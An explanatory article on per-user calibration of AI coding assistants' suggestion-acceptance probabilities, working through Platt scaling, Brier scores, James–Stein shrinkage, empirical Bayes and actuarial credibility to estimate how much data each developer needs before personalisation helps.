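# Partially pooled calibration of AI coding tools: how much data per user personalisation needs

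## What does it mean to calibrate a coding assistant's confidence for one user?

AI coding assistants use a large language model to suggest code inside a developer's editor, from the rest of a line to a whole function. Many suggestions are wrong or unwanted, so it is useful to estimate the probability that the developer will keep each one. The assistant can then hold back weak suggestions, or the developer can decide how closely to read them. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that the developer keeps about 30% of the suggestions marked 30%. Most work on code models fits one correction to the probabilities using everybody's data. But developers differ in what they accept, so an engineer could instead fit a separate correction for each developer, or one that stays close to the common correction until there is enough data from that developer to justify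 moving away. Statisticians call this last approach partial pooling. The practical difficulty is knowing how much data each developer must supply before personalising the correction is worthwhile.

Each data point for calibration comes from one suggestion. When a developer pauses mid-line, the model generates a suggestion token by token (a token is a word fragment or symbol) and assigns each token a probability. The confidence score is an average of these probabilities. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025), a study of telemetry from JetBrains users, uses the geometric mean. The developer then accepts or dismisses the suggestion. The log records the score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for accepted and 0 for dismissed.

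The score is based on token probabilities, which measure how likely a piece of text is to follow the text before it, not how likely a developer is to keep it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example of two solutions to the same task with similar average confidence, one of which fails its tests because it compares only neighbouring elements of a list instead of every pair. A developer's decision to keep code is also an imperfect sign that the code is correct. Turning the score into a probability of the outcome that matters requires a calibration map, which is a function fitted after the model has been trained.

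### Right on average, wrong for each

Suppose an assistant assigns 80% confidence to equal numbers of suggestions for two developers, Ana and Ben. Ana keeps 65% of hers and Ben keeps 95% of his. Together they keep 80%, so the assistant's confidence passes any calibration test on their pooled log. But the 80% figure is 15 percentage points too high for Ana and 15 points too low for Ben.

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, make the same point about kinds of code. They write that calibration is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds only on average over all cases, so a perfectly calibrated model can be underconfident on bubble sort and overconfident on homomorphic encryption. They corrected Qwen3 Coder's confidence with a single map for 40 programming languages. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between stated and observed success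 then works out at about 7 percentage points on low-complexity problems and about 50 on problems in Rust.

Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group as well as overall. If each user is treated as a group, this means calibrating for each user. That is harder than calibrating for each programming language, because a benchmark can supply plenty of problems in each of a few dozen languages, whereas an assistant may have hundreds of thousands of users, many of whom have seen only a handful of suggestions.

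### Platt scaling

The usual calibration map for code models is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with two parameters:

logit p = a + b·s

Here logit p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitting picks the values of a and b that make the logged outcomes most likely. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with average token confidence as s. Some authors use the raw score as s, and others use its logarithm. The parameters are easiest to interpret if s is the logit of the raw score, because a = 0 and b = 1 then leave the score unchanged.

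The intercept a moves every prediction by the same amount in log-odds, so it corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence. Ana's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, but her true odds are about 1.86 to 1, so she needs an intercept of −0.77. Ben needs +1.56. If those shifts hold across the whole range, a suggestion with a score of 50% has a 32% chance with Ana and an 83% chance with Ben.

The slope b sets how strongly the calibrated probability depends on the model's score. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 80% becomes 67% and a score of 20% becomes 33%, which corrects a model whose scores are too extreme at both ends. At b = 0, every suggestion receives the same probability. Two developers can have the same intercept but different slopes. One might accept nearly everything the model is sure of and little else, while the other's choices hardly depend on the score.

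As long as the slope b is positive, Platt scaling changes the confidence values of a user's suggestions but not their order. If the original score is poor at ranking good suggestions above bad ones, the calibrated probability will be equally poor at it.

### Three measures of error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean stated probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions grouped by stated probability, with each bin weighted by its size. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all predictions, and lower is better. The Brier skill score is the fraction by which the map lowers the Brier score relative to a reference forecast, usually one that always predicts the base rate r, the overall fraction kept. That forecast has a Brier score of r(1 − r). A skill score of zero means the map does no better than the base rate, and a negative score means it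 does worse.

For example, suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions. It marks five at 80%, and the developer keeps three of them. It marks the other five at 20%, and the developer keeps one. Confidence is 20 points too high in the first bin and exact in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared errors add up to 2.2, so the Brier score is 0.22. The base rate is 40%, which gives a reference score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The skill score is therefore 0.02/0.24, or about 0.08.

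| Forecast for the same ten suggestions | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 60% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The forecast in the last row always predicts the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which suggestion is better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) includes this point in its definition of calibration. This constant forecast has a better ECE than the forecast in the first row, even though the first row's forecast separates stronger suggestions from weaker ones.

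When a score carries little signal, Platt scaling drives the slope b towards zero and moves all predictions close to the base rate. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps to average token probability for 14 models repairing security flaws. When success was judged by static-analysis checks, 11 of the 14 maps put every prediction in a single bin. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They prompted AI agents to estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01. However, the chance that a correct patch had received a higher estimate than an incorrect one was only 0.58, compared with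 0.50 for guessing, and rescaling could not raise it.

Once maps are personal, a skill score depends on whose base rate is the reference. For a developer with true rate r, a constant forecast q has an expected Brier score of r(1 − r) + (q − r)². Forecasting 80% for both developers gives an expected score of 0.25 on Ana's suggestions and 0.07 on Ben's, an average of 0.16. Forecasting each developer's own rate lowers the average to 0.1375, a skill score of 0.14 against the common base rate. Against their own base rates the skill is zero, because a forecast of 65% for every one of Ana's suggestions doesn't separate her good ones from her bad ones. Both skill scores are correct, so a claim that personalisation "improved skill" means little unless it states the reference.

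### What researchers have found on code models

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of calibration for generated code. It tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing lines and repairing one-line bugs, and counted an output as correct mainly when it passed the available tests. Raw confidence was poorly calibrated. Among line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but some of that improvement came from confidence scores collapsing to the base rate. Skill scores were only 0.07 to 0.09 for line completion with token-probability scores, and there was little or no skill for program repair.

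Two secondary results from the same study bear on personal maps. Applying a map fitted to line completion to function writing lowered the average skill score from 0.12 to −1.28, so a map borrowed from the wrong population can do far worse than simply forecasting the base rate. When the map was refitted on random subsets of the data, it could need more than 64 examples to reach positive skill, and it kept improving into the hundreds. Those examples were benchmark problems, not one person's decisions, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much data it takes to fit two parameters from scratch.

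Later studies have mostly confirmed that rescaling easily corrects the overall level of confidence but does less to help tell good code from bad. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 uncertainty measures, taken during or after generation, on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. None reached a ranking accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50, and their calibrated scores had little skill beyond each benchmark's pass rate. Campos and colleagues report better results on newer reasoning models. Plain Platt scaling reached skill scores between 0.06 and 0.38, and a multicalibration method that also used programming language, code length and complexity beat it in all eight comparisons, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76. The top score is probably inflated because it comes from GPT-OSS on a benchmark where that model failed mostly by producing no usable code, which a measure of code length would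 easily detect. The improvement still held across models and benchmarks, so extra information about the code adds skill that refitting the same confidence score does not.

Other studies have changed the confidence score or the unit of code it applies to. Lin and colleagues found that, for revising existing code, the probability of the least likely token worked better than averages over the whole output. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used a small model's internal states to predict which lines would need editing, and reached a skill score of about 0.2. Nearly all this work judges code by whether it passes tests or matches a known fix. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) extends the work to security vulnerabilities, but none of these studies includes users.

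### One map, many maps, or something between

With logs from many developers, there are three ways to fit the maps.

A population map fits one a and one b to everyone's data. With millions of events, it has almost no variance, meaning a fresh sample of logs would give nearly the same map. Its error is bias, so Ana's 15-point gap never shrinks, however long she uses the tool.

A separate personal map uses only one developer's data. With enough stable data, it converges to that developer's true pattern, as closely as a logistic curve can fit it, but until then it is noisy. After ten suggestions marked 80%, Ana's observed acceptance rate has a standard error of 15 points, as large as the error the map is supposed to correct. A full map is harder to estimate than a single rate. The data cannot determine its slope if all the scores are alike, and if a new user keeps all of the first five suggestions,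 an unregularised logistic fit has no finite solution because the likelihood keeps rising as the intercept grows.

Results from Campos and colleagues suggest the same weakness with groups of problems. One of their methods corrects each combination of group and confidence bin separately, and they warn that some combinations can contain very few examples. This method did worse than the base rate in six of eight comparisons, while plain Platt scaling, which ignores groups, always did better than the base rate.

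A partially pooled map is a personal map pulled towards the population map, strongly while the user has little data and less as the record grows. This adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. The closest scheme in the literature on code models is that of Koohestani and colleagues, who start each developer's map from the general one and update it as that developer's record grows. Lin and colleagues group problems instead of people. Their local Platt scaling clusters similar coding problems, fits a map to each cluster, and can fall back on the global map for problems that belong to no cluster. In code revision prompted by reviewers' comments, this lowered the ECE for 12 of 14 models, by 0.03 to 0.16, when success meant any progress towards the reviewer's fix and the confidence score was the probability of the least likely token. They report the best settings from a search, which may slightly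 overstate the gains. Each problem gets either its cluster's map or the global one, with no blending of the two, and the smallest cluster size they considered was 50 examples, to give the regression enough data. Under partial pooling, a developer with 20 suggestions would already get a map slightly different from the population map.

How soon a personal estimate becomes as accurate as the population figure depends heavily on the person. For Ana, a separate acceptance rate matches the accuracy of the population's 80% after about ten suggestions. For a developer whose true rate is 78%, the population figure is off by only two points, and a separate rate needs roughly 430 suggestions to match it. Nobody knows in advance how far a new user's true rate is from 80%, so any general answer has to be an average over users.

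"How much data per user?" can mean two things. The first is the crossover, the number of observations at which the personal map first has a lower expected error than the population map, averaged over users. This is a natural question for separate maps. It is much less useful for partially pooled ones because, with the right amount of pooling, the personal map can have a lower expected error on average from the first observation, by an amount no developer would notice.

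The question can also be when the personal map is ahead by enough to matter, which requires choosing a threshold. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. That is a convenient threshold, but there is no particular reason to apply it to code completion. In the example of Ana and Ben, knowing both rates perfectly gives a skill score of 0.14, so reaching 0.05 takes a little over a third of the possible gain. Where developers are more alike, the maximum may be below 0.05, and no amount of data about their acceptance rates will reach the threshold. A product team might prefer to count how many of the assistant's decisions the personal map changes. If the assistant hides every suggestion below 30%, the map matters to the extent that it moves suggestions across that line, so a correction from 80% to 65% changes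 nothing Ana sees.

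## Why does pulling individual estimates toward the group average reduce error?

Partial pooling moves Ana's estimate towards the group average, even though that average is wrong for her. Until the 1950s, most statisticians would have advised against this. They would have estimated each developer's acceptance rate from that developer's own average, ignoring the other developers. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, proved that this is not the best way to keep total squared error low when there are three or more averages to estimate.

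### The theorem

Suppose we have p averages, x₁ to xₚ, each normally distributed around its own true value with the same known variance, and we choose units so that this variance is 1. If we estimate each true value by its own average, the expected total squared error is p, whatever the true values are.

Stein's first paper showed that something better exists. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for it. Pick a target m before looking at the data, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − m)². Then use

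estimate of the i-th true value = m + c·(xᵢ − m), where c = 1 − (p − 2)/S

When p is 3 or more, the expected total squared error is less than p, the expected error of the raw averages, for every possible set of true values. If all the true values equal the target m, it is only 2, so with 18 averages it falls from 18 to 2. As the true values move away from m, the expected error rises towards p but never reaches it. A badly chosen target therefore brings little improvement but doesn't make the expected total worse. With one or two averages, no estimator beats the raw averages for every set of true values.

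In practice people rarely have a fixed target, so they use the mean of the averages instead. Estimating the target uses up some of the information, so p − 3 replaces p − 2 and the guarantee needs at least four averages. If S is so small that c is negative, it is better to set c to zero, which gives everyone the group mean.

### Observed averages are too spread out

Each observed average is a true value plus noise. The noise moves some averages up and others down, which tends to spread them out. If T is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and the target, the expected value of S is T + p, the real spread plus one unit of noise for each average. The highest and lowest averages in a group are probably extreme partly because of luck.

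Multiplying every distance by c reduces the noise but introduces bias. The expected total squared error becomes

c²·p + (1 − c)²·T

With no pooling (c = 1), all of the error is noise. Lowering c to 0.99 removes about 2% of the noise and adds a bias term of only 0.0001·T, so a small enough pull always reduces the total error. The best value of c is T/(T + p). If the real differences are as large as the noise (T = p), the best c is one half, which halves the total error.

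This argument works even for a single average, so it does not explain why the theorem needs at least three. The best pull, p/(T + p), depends on T, which is unknown. James and Stein therefore replace it with (p − 2)/S, which uses the observed spread, S, to estimate how much of that spread is noise. With only one or two averages, S varies too much for this method to guarantee lower error whatever the true values are.

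In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson use regression lines to explain why pulling estimates toward the group average reduces error. Using the raw average as the estimate amounts to drawing a 45-degree line on a plot of true values against observed ones. That line is right for predicting the observed rate in a log from the developer's true rate. An engineer needs to predict the true rate from the log, and the best line for that is flatter.

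### Eighteen baseball players

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known demonstration. It uses the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. A batting average is hits divided by at-bats, so it is a success rate, much like the share of suggestions that a developer keeps.

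Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that each had a variance of about 1. The formula then gave c = 0.209, which means that each estimate keeps about a fifth of the player's distance from the group mean. These are the results for seven of the players, converted back to batting averages:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
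| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. In batting-average terms, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about .065 before shrinkage and .035 after it. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Rodriguez and Swoboda.

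Shrinkage worked so well here because most of the early spread was luck. The 18 early averages had a standard deviation of about .070. If every player had the same ability, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .066 over 45 at-bats. Over the rest of the season, with several hundred at-bats for most players, the standard deviation was only about .038.

Tukey had said in 1972 that the reduction in error would not exceed 10% in practice, but in this example it was 71%. Efron and Morris admit that they contrived the example to illustrate the method, though they deliberately included Clemente, a known outlier whom they expected to count against it. The size of the reduction depends on how much individuals really differ compared with the noise in their averages, so it does not carry over to other settings. Professional batters are fairly alike, and 45 at-bats is a short record.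 Developers who differ more, or who have longer logs, would gain less.

### The group supplies the prior

The formula looks less odd from a Bayesian point of view. Suppose that developers' true acceptance rates vary around a population mean M with variance τ², the between-user variance. Let σ² be the within-user variance, which is the noise in a single observation from one developer. For a developer with n observations and an average of x̄, the estimate that minimises expected squared error, if both distributions are normal, is

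M + w·(x̄ − M), where w = n/(n + k) and k = σ²/τ²

The prior strength k is the number of a developer's own observations that carry as much weight as the population mean, so at n = k the estimate lies halfway between the developer's own average and the population mean. k is larger when observations are noisier and smaller when the real differences between developers are greater.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs values for M and τ² before the data arrive, but with many developers, both can be estimated from the data. The mean of all the averages estimates M, and the variation among the averages beyond what chance would produce estimates τ². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and the James–Stein formula is an example. The baseball value of c = 0.209 after 45 at-bats corresponds to a k of about 170, so a player would need about 170 at-bats before his own record counted as much as the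 group average.

Estimating the prior adds some error, but only a little when the group is large. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that, when the group mean is known, the expected error exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian estimate by a fraction 2/(N·A), where N is the number of averages and A is the ratio of real variance to noise variance. When A = 1, the excess is 20% with ten averages and 0.2% with 1,000 developers. If those developers' logs are so short that A is only 0.1, the excess is still only 2%. A coding assistant with many users therefore loses almost no accuracy by learning the prior from its own logs.

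The basic formula pulls everyone by the same proportion, which is why Efron and Morris needed players with equal numbers of at-bats. Developers' logs vary greatly in length. A second example in the same paper deals with unequal sample sizes, using rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The researchers had tested 5,171 people, but some cities had much smaller samples than others. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above what its age structure predicted, with a standard error of 30 points, and the method cut that excess to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its excess fell only to 19%. The first city dropped to twelfth place in the ranking, and the second moved to the top. Ranking developers by raw acceptance rate would have the same fault, with many of those with short logs placed near the top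 or bottom.

### The actuaries' version

Insurers had faced this problem for decades. A company with a standard premium for a class of clients must decide how far one client's claims should change that client's price. Actuaries call the weight given to the client's own record its credibility. Longley-Cook (1962), in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who wrote in 1950, before Stein's proof, that because insurers set thousands of rates at once, they could require a group of estimates to be unbiased in the aggregate instead of requiring each one to be unbiased. Bailey wrote that this substantially reduced the error variance. Partial pooling likewise accepts some bias in individual estimates to reduce the overall error.

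Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, looked for the weighted average of the client's record and the overall mean with the smallest expected squared error. He found that the weight on the client's record should be n/(n + k), where k is the same ratio of variances as before. His derivation makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, so it applies to kept-or-dismissed outcomes as well as to normal ones. It does assume that each client's risk stays the same over time, whereas a developer's habits may change. Bühlmann also remarked that nobody had yet tried to estimate the two variances from earlier observations, which empirical Bayes methods now do.

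An older rule asks when a body of data is large enough to stand alone. Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, called a premium dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen distance of the true one. Later actuaries called this standard full credibility, and Longley-Cook gives 1,082 claims as the figure in frequent use. It comes from requiring a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of the expected number. A count of N random, independent claims has a standard deviation of about √N, or 1/√N as a proportion of the count. A normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Setting 1.645/√N equal to 0.05 gives

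N = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Mowbray's version for yes-or-no events multiplies the required number of events by the chance that the event does not happen. By that standard, a developer who keeps 80% of suggestions needs about 270 suggestions before their acceptance rate is fully credible, and one who keeps 30% needs about 2,500.

These figures show how many observations make a developer's own average precise, but they don't account for how much developers differ, and so how accurate the population rate already is. Suppose k is 20. After 200 suggestions, a developer's own average has, on average, a tenth of the squared error of the population rate, yet a developer who keeps 30% of suggestions would have to wait for another 2,300 before using it. If k is 5,000, the same developer would switch after 2,500 suggestions to an average that still has twice the squared error of the population rate.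 Longley-Cook acknowledges that the probability and the tolerance are arbitrary, and that too high a standard makes premiums slow to respond to changed conditions.

When data fell short of the standard, actuaries usually gave it partial credibility, often the square root of the fraction of the standard it had reached. A product team that turns personalisation on after a fixed number of suggestions uses the threshold without the partial weight. Even if the team puts the switch at the best place, n = k, its expected squared error there is twice that of the gradual weight. At that point, the developer's own average and the population rate each have an expected squared error of τ². Their errors are independent, so blending the two equally, as the gradual weight does there, reduces the expected squared error to τ²/2.

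### Should unrelated people inform one another?

It seems strange that Clemente's record should change the prediction for Munson, since one player's hits have no influence on the other's. Even more strangely, the theorem doesn't require the quantities to be related at all. In *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, a 1977 Scientific American article, Efron and Morris added the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages, and the guarantee still held for the combined list.

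Vassend and colleagues use this example to show that shrinkage can give inconsistent estimates depending on how the data are recorded. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, shrinkage pulls the estimate down towards the group mean of about 27%. But if an analyst had instead recorded the 60% that are domestic, shrinkage would have pulled that figure down too, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%. Either choice lowers the expected total error, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. They note that some statisticians would use shrinkage only when prior information identifies a target that is not arbitrary.

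The size of the pull depends on the spread of the whole list, so adding an unrelated quantity mostly weakens the pooling. In the baseball example, the formula removes 79% of each player's distance from the mean. Suppose the car figure came from a sample of 45 cars. Adding the share of foreign cars (40%) would lower the pull to about 71%, and adding the share of domestic cars (60%) would lower it to about 40%. The total error would still be lower than without shrinkage, but the batters' estimates would be more accurate if the car figure were left out.

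A large gain therefore needs a group whose members are plausibly similar. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that before seeing the logs, an analyst could swap the developers' names without changing any expectation about their rates. Exchangeable developers can still differ widely, and they don't have to influence one another. The condition fails if the analyst already knows something that predicts who will accept more suggestions, such as that students accept more than senior engineers.

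The remedy is to use that knowledge to choose the target. Stein suggested splitting a large collection into parts and shrinking each part separately. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes a smoother method, using kidney-function scores that decline with age. Each person's score moves towards the value predicted for their age, not the overall mean. A developer's estimate could likewise move towards a prediction based on their experience or main programming language. Users of one coding assistant are already a more natural group than batters and cars, and a product team would use the population rate for a newcomer anyway.

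### Lower total error, but not for everyone

The theorem applies to the sum of the squared errors, so estimates for some individuals can get worse, as Stein pointed out in his first paper. In his worst case, one true value lies far from the target and all the others are exactly on it, so pulling the estimates toward the target greatly increases the error for that one individual. Efron and Morris put the limit on an individual's expected squared error at about p/4 times that of the person's own average, where p is the number of individuals. For their 18 players, the limit is 4.6 times.

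A simulation in the same textbook chapter shows a milder case. Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage towards zero lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine values in that range. It raised the squared error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. Similarly, a separate estimate can be more accurate for a developer with very unusual habits.

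Efron and Morris's solution is to cap how far shrinkage can move any estimate from the individual's own average. With a cap of about two-thirds of a standard error, the worst-case figure for the baseball players fell from 4.6 to 1.5, and the method kept 80% of its expected savings. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But the cap made Munson's estimate worse, lowering it from .244 to .218. His slow start was mostly bad luck, and he hit .316 for the rest of the season.

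## How many observations does a user need before a personal acceptance rate helps?

The simplest thing to personalise is a developer's acceptance rate. A forecast based on this rate alone ignores the confidence score and gives all of one developer's suggestions the same probability, so there is only one number to estimate for each person. Simple algebra shows how much data this takes, provided that the engineer knows the mean μ and the variance τ² of developers' true rates, and that each suggestion is an independent observation. (In real logs, neighbouring suggestions are often related.)

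If a developer has kept a fraction x̄ of n suggestions, the engineer could forecast the developer's next decision with the population mean μ, the raw rate x̄, or the shrunken rate μ + w·(x̄ − μ). Here w = n/(n + k) and k = σ²/τ², as before.

### Three expected errors

Using the population mean to estimate a developer's true rate gives an error equal to the difference between that rate and the mean. The expected squared error across all developers is therefore τ², and a longer log does not reduce it.

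The raw rate is right on average but noisy. A single decision has variance σ², so the average of n decisions has an expected squared error of σ²/n.

The shrunken rate multiplies the noise by w and the developer's distance from the mean by 1 − w. Its expected squared error is

w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·τ²

Substituting w = n/(n + k) and σ² = k·τ² reduces this to

τ²·k/(n + k)

Because τ²·k equals σ², the same quantity can be written as σ²/(n + k), which is the error of a raw rate based on n + k suggestions. Knowing the population therefore reduces the error as much as k more suggestions from each developer would.

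The raw rate has a lower expected error than the population mean when σ²/n is below τ², that is, when n is greater than k. The shrunken rate has a lower expected error than the population mean from the first suggestion, because k/(n + k) is below 1 as soon as n is 1. It also has a lower expected error than the raw rate at every n.

With n suggestions from a developer, the improvement over the population mean is τ²·n/(n + k). This reaches half of its maximum at n = k and 90% at n = 9·k. Reaching a fraction f of the maximum takes k·f/(1 − f) suggestions, so going from 90% to 99% takes another 90·k.

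Far from the crossover, one of the simpler methods does almost as well as the shrunken rate. The population mean's squared error is only 11% higher than the shrunken rate's at n = k/9, and the raw rate's is only 11% higher at n = 9k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove a similar but more general result in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train models together without sharing their raw data. The theorem shows that if the clients' best parameters differ by less than a certain threshold, a single global model has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, while above the threshold separate models that each client trains alone do. With equal amounts of data, the threshold is a squared difference of about 1/n, which for acceptance rates corresponds to n around k.

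A product team could therefore test both methods on new data and keep the better one, as Chen and colleagues suggest, without estimating k. Their result ignores constant factors, and they note that more sophisticated methods may do better in practice. For an acceptance rate, the constant is at most 2, which is the penalty for switching abruptly at n = k.

### A population that keeps 26% of suggestions

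Suppose that developers keep 26% of suggestions on average. A decision by a randomly chosen developer has a variance of μ(1 − μ) = 0.1924. Some of that comes from differences between developers, so the within-user variance is σ² = μ(1 − μ) − τ². Three illustrative values of τ give very different answers:

| Standard deviation between users (τ) | k, the crossover for the raw rate | Suggestions for 90% of the possible gain |
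|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 684 |
| 0.03 | 213 | 1,915 |

Halving τ slightly more than quadruples k. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each forecast of the developer's true rate, in percentage points:

| τ | Forecast | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Population mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.10 | Raw rate | 19.1 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
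| 0.10 | Shrunken rate | 8.9 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | Population mean | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | Raw rate | 19.5 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | Shrunken rate | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.03 | Population mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | Raw rate | 19.6 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.03 | Shrunken rate | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The raw rate is about equally noisy in all three cases, but the population mean is more accurate when τ is smaller. After 20 suggestions, the raw rate is slightly better than the population mean if τ is 0.10, but its typical error is more than three times the population mean's if τ is 0.03. Shrinkage avoids that larger error, though with τ = 0.03 it improves very little on the population mean in the first 20 suggestions.

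### Updating one developer's rate

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual way to shrink the estimates is to describe the population with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameters, α and β, act like counts of suggestions that the developer kept and dismissed before the log began. They add up to k, and α/(α + β) is the population mean. With τ = 0.10, α is 4.74 and β is 13.50.

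Suppose a new developer keeps 4 of the first 10 suggestions. The update adds 4 to α and 6 to β, which gives 8.74 and 19.50. The new estimate is 8.74/28.24, or 31%, which is between the population mean of 26% and the developer's raw rate of 40%. The shrinkage formula gives the same estimate, since the weight is 10/28.24 = 0.354 and 26 + 0.354 × 14 ≈ 31. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an actuarial textbook chapter first written by Gary Dean, explains that this agreement is exact for the beta distribution.

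Ten suggestions leave a lot of uncertainty, reducing the standard deviation of the developer's rate only from 10 percentage points to about 8.5. The same record would move the estimate to 27.6% if τ were 0.05 and to 26.6% if τ were 0.03. With τ = 0.10, a developer who dismissed all ten would get an estimate of 17%, whereas the raw rate would give a forecast of 0%.

Real acceptance rates may not follow a beta distribution. Developers might fall into two camps, with half keeping 16% of suggestions and half keeping 36%, which also gives a mean of 26% and a τ of 0.10. An engineer who knew this would estimate 33% after 4 acceptances in 10, but the 31% estimate is still safe to use. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) presents a theorem that, among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the beta is the one for which even the best estimate has the largest expected error.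 The simple update has that same expected error whatever the shape, so wrongly assuming a beta may miss a more accurate estimate but doesn't make the expected error larger than the formula predicts.

### The gain in Brier score is at most τ²

A better estimate of a developer's rate is useful only if it improves the forecasts. Any error in the rate raises the expected Brier score of a constant forecast by the square of that error, so replacing the population mean with a perfect personal rate lowers the average Brier score by τ². In the three cases above, this reduces the starting score of 0.1924 by 0.01, 0.0025 or 0.0009.

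In calibration research, this part of the error is called grouping loss. It arises when cases with different true probabilities get the same forecast, as with Ana and Ben. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that for the Brier score, it equals the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that recalibration cannot directly reduce this loss unless it separates the cases. To remove the τ² loss, the assistant has to know which user each suggestion is for.

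The largest possible gain from a personal acceptance rate, measured as a Brier skill score against the population's base rate, is 1/(k + 1). With τ = 0.10 this is 0.052, just above the minimum of 0.05 that Spiess and colleagues mention from weather forecasting. Reaching 0.05 would take about 460 suggestions per developer. With τ = 0.05 the maximum is 0.013, and with τ = 0.03 it is 0.005, so no amount of data would bring the gain to 0.05 in those populations.

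If the threshold is lowered to a 0.001 improvement in the Brier score, a user needs about two suggestions when τ is 0.10 and about 51 when τ is 0.05. When τ is 0.03, no amount of data is enough. When developers are more alike, each must supply more data to reach the same improvement, and the possible gain is smaller.

### About half of developers gain at first

All of these results are averages over developers. For one developer whose true rate is a distance d from the mean, the population mean has a squared error of d², and the shrunken rate has an expected squared error of w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·d². The shrunken rate is better if

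d² > σ²/(n + 2k)

This assumes that every developer's decisions are equally noisy, as in the normal model. With yes-or-no data, the variance depends on the developer's true acceptance rate θ, so θ(1 − θ) replaces σ² in the numerator.

When n is very small, the right-hand side is close to σ²/(2k), which is τ²/2. A developer therefore gains only if their true rate is more than about 0.71 standard deviations from the mean. If true rates are normally distributed, 48% of developers are that far from the mean, so slightly more than half would have been better off, in expectation, with the population mean.

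The average still improves because the gains are larger than the losses. For a short log, the expected reduction in a developer's squared error is approximately (n/k)·(2d² − τ²). A developer at the mean loses (n/k)·τ², about as much as the average developer gains, while one two standard deviations from the mean gains seven times as much. With τ = 0.10, the largest expected loss after one suggestion is about 0.0005 in the Brier score, which is too small to notice.

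The condition becomes easier to meet as the log grows. With τ = 0.10, the share of developers who gain rises to 57% at 20 suggestions, 71% at 100 and 85% at 500. Those who still lose have acceptance rates very close to the population mean, so there was little to correct.

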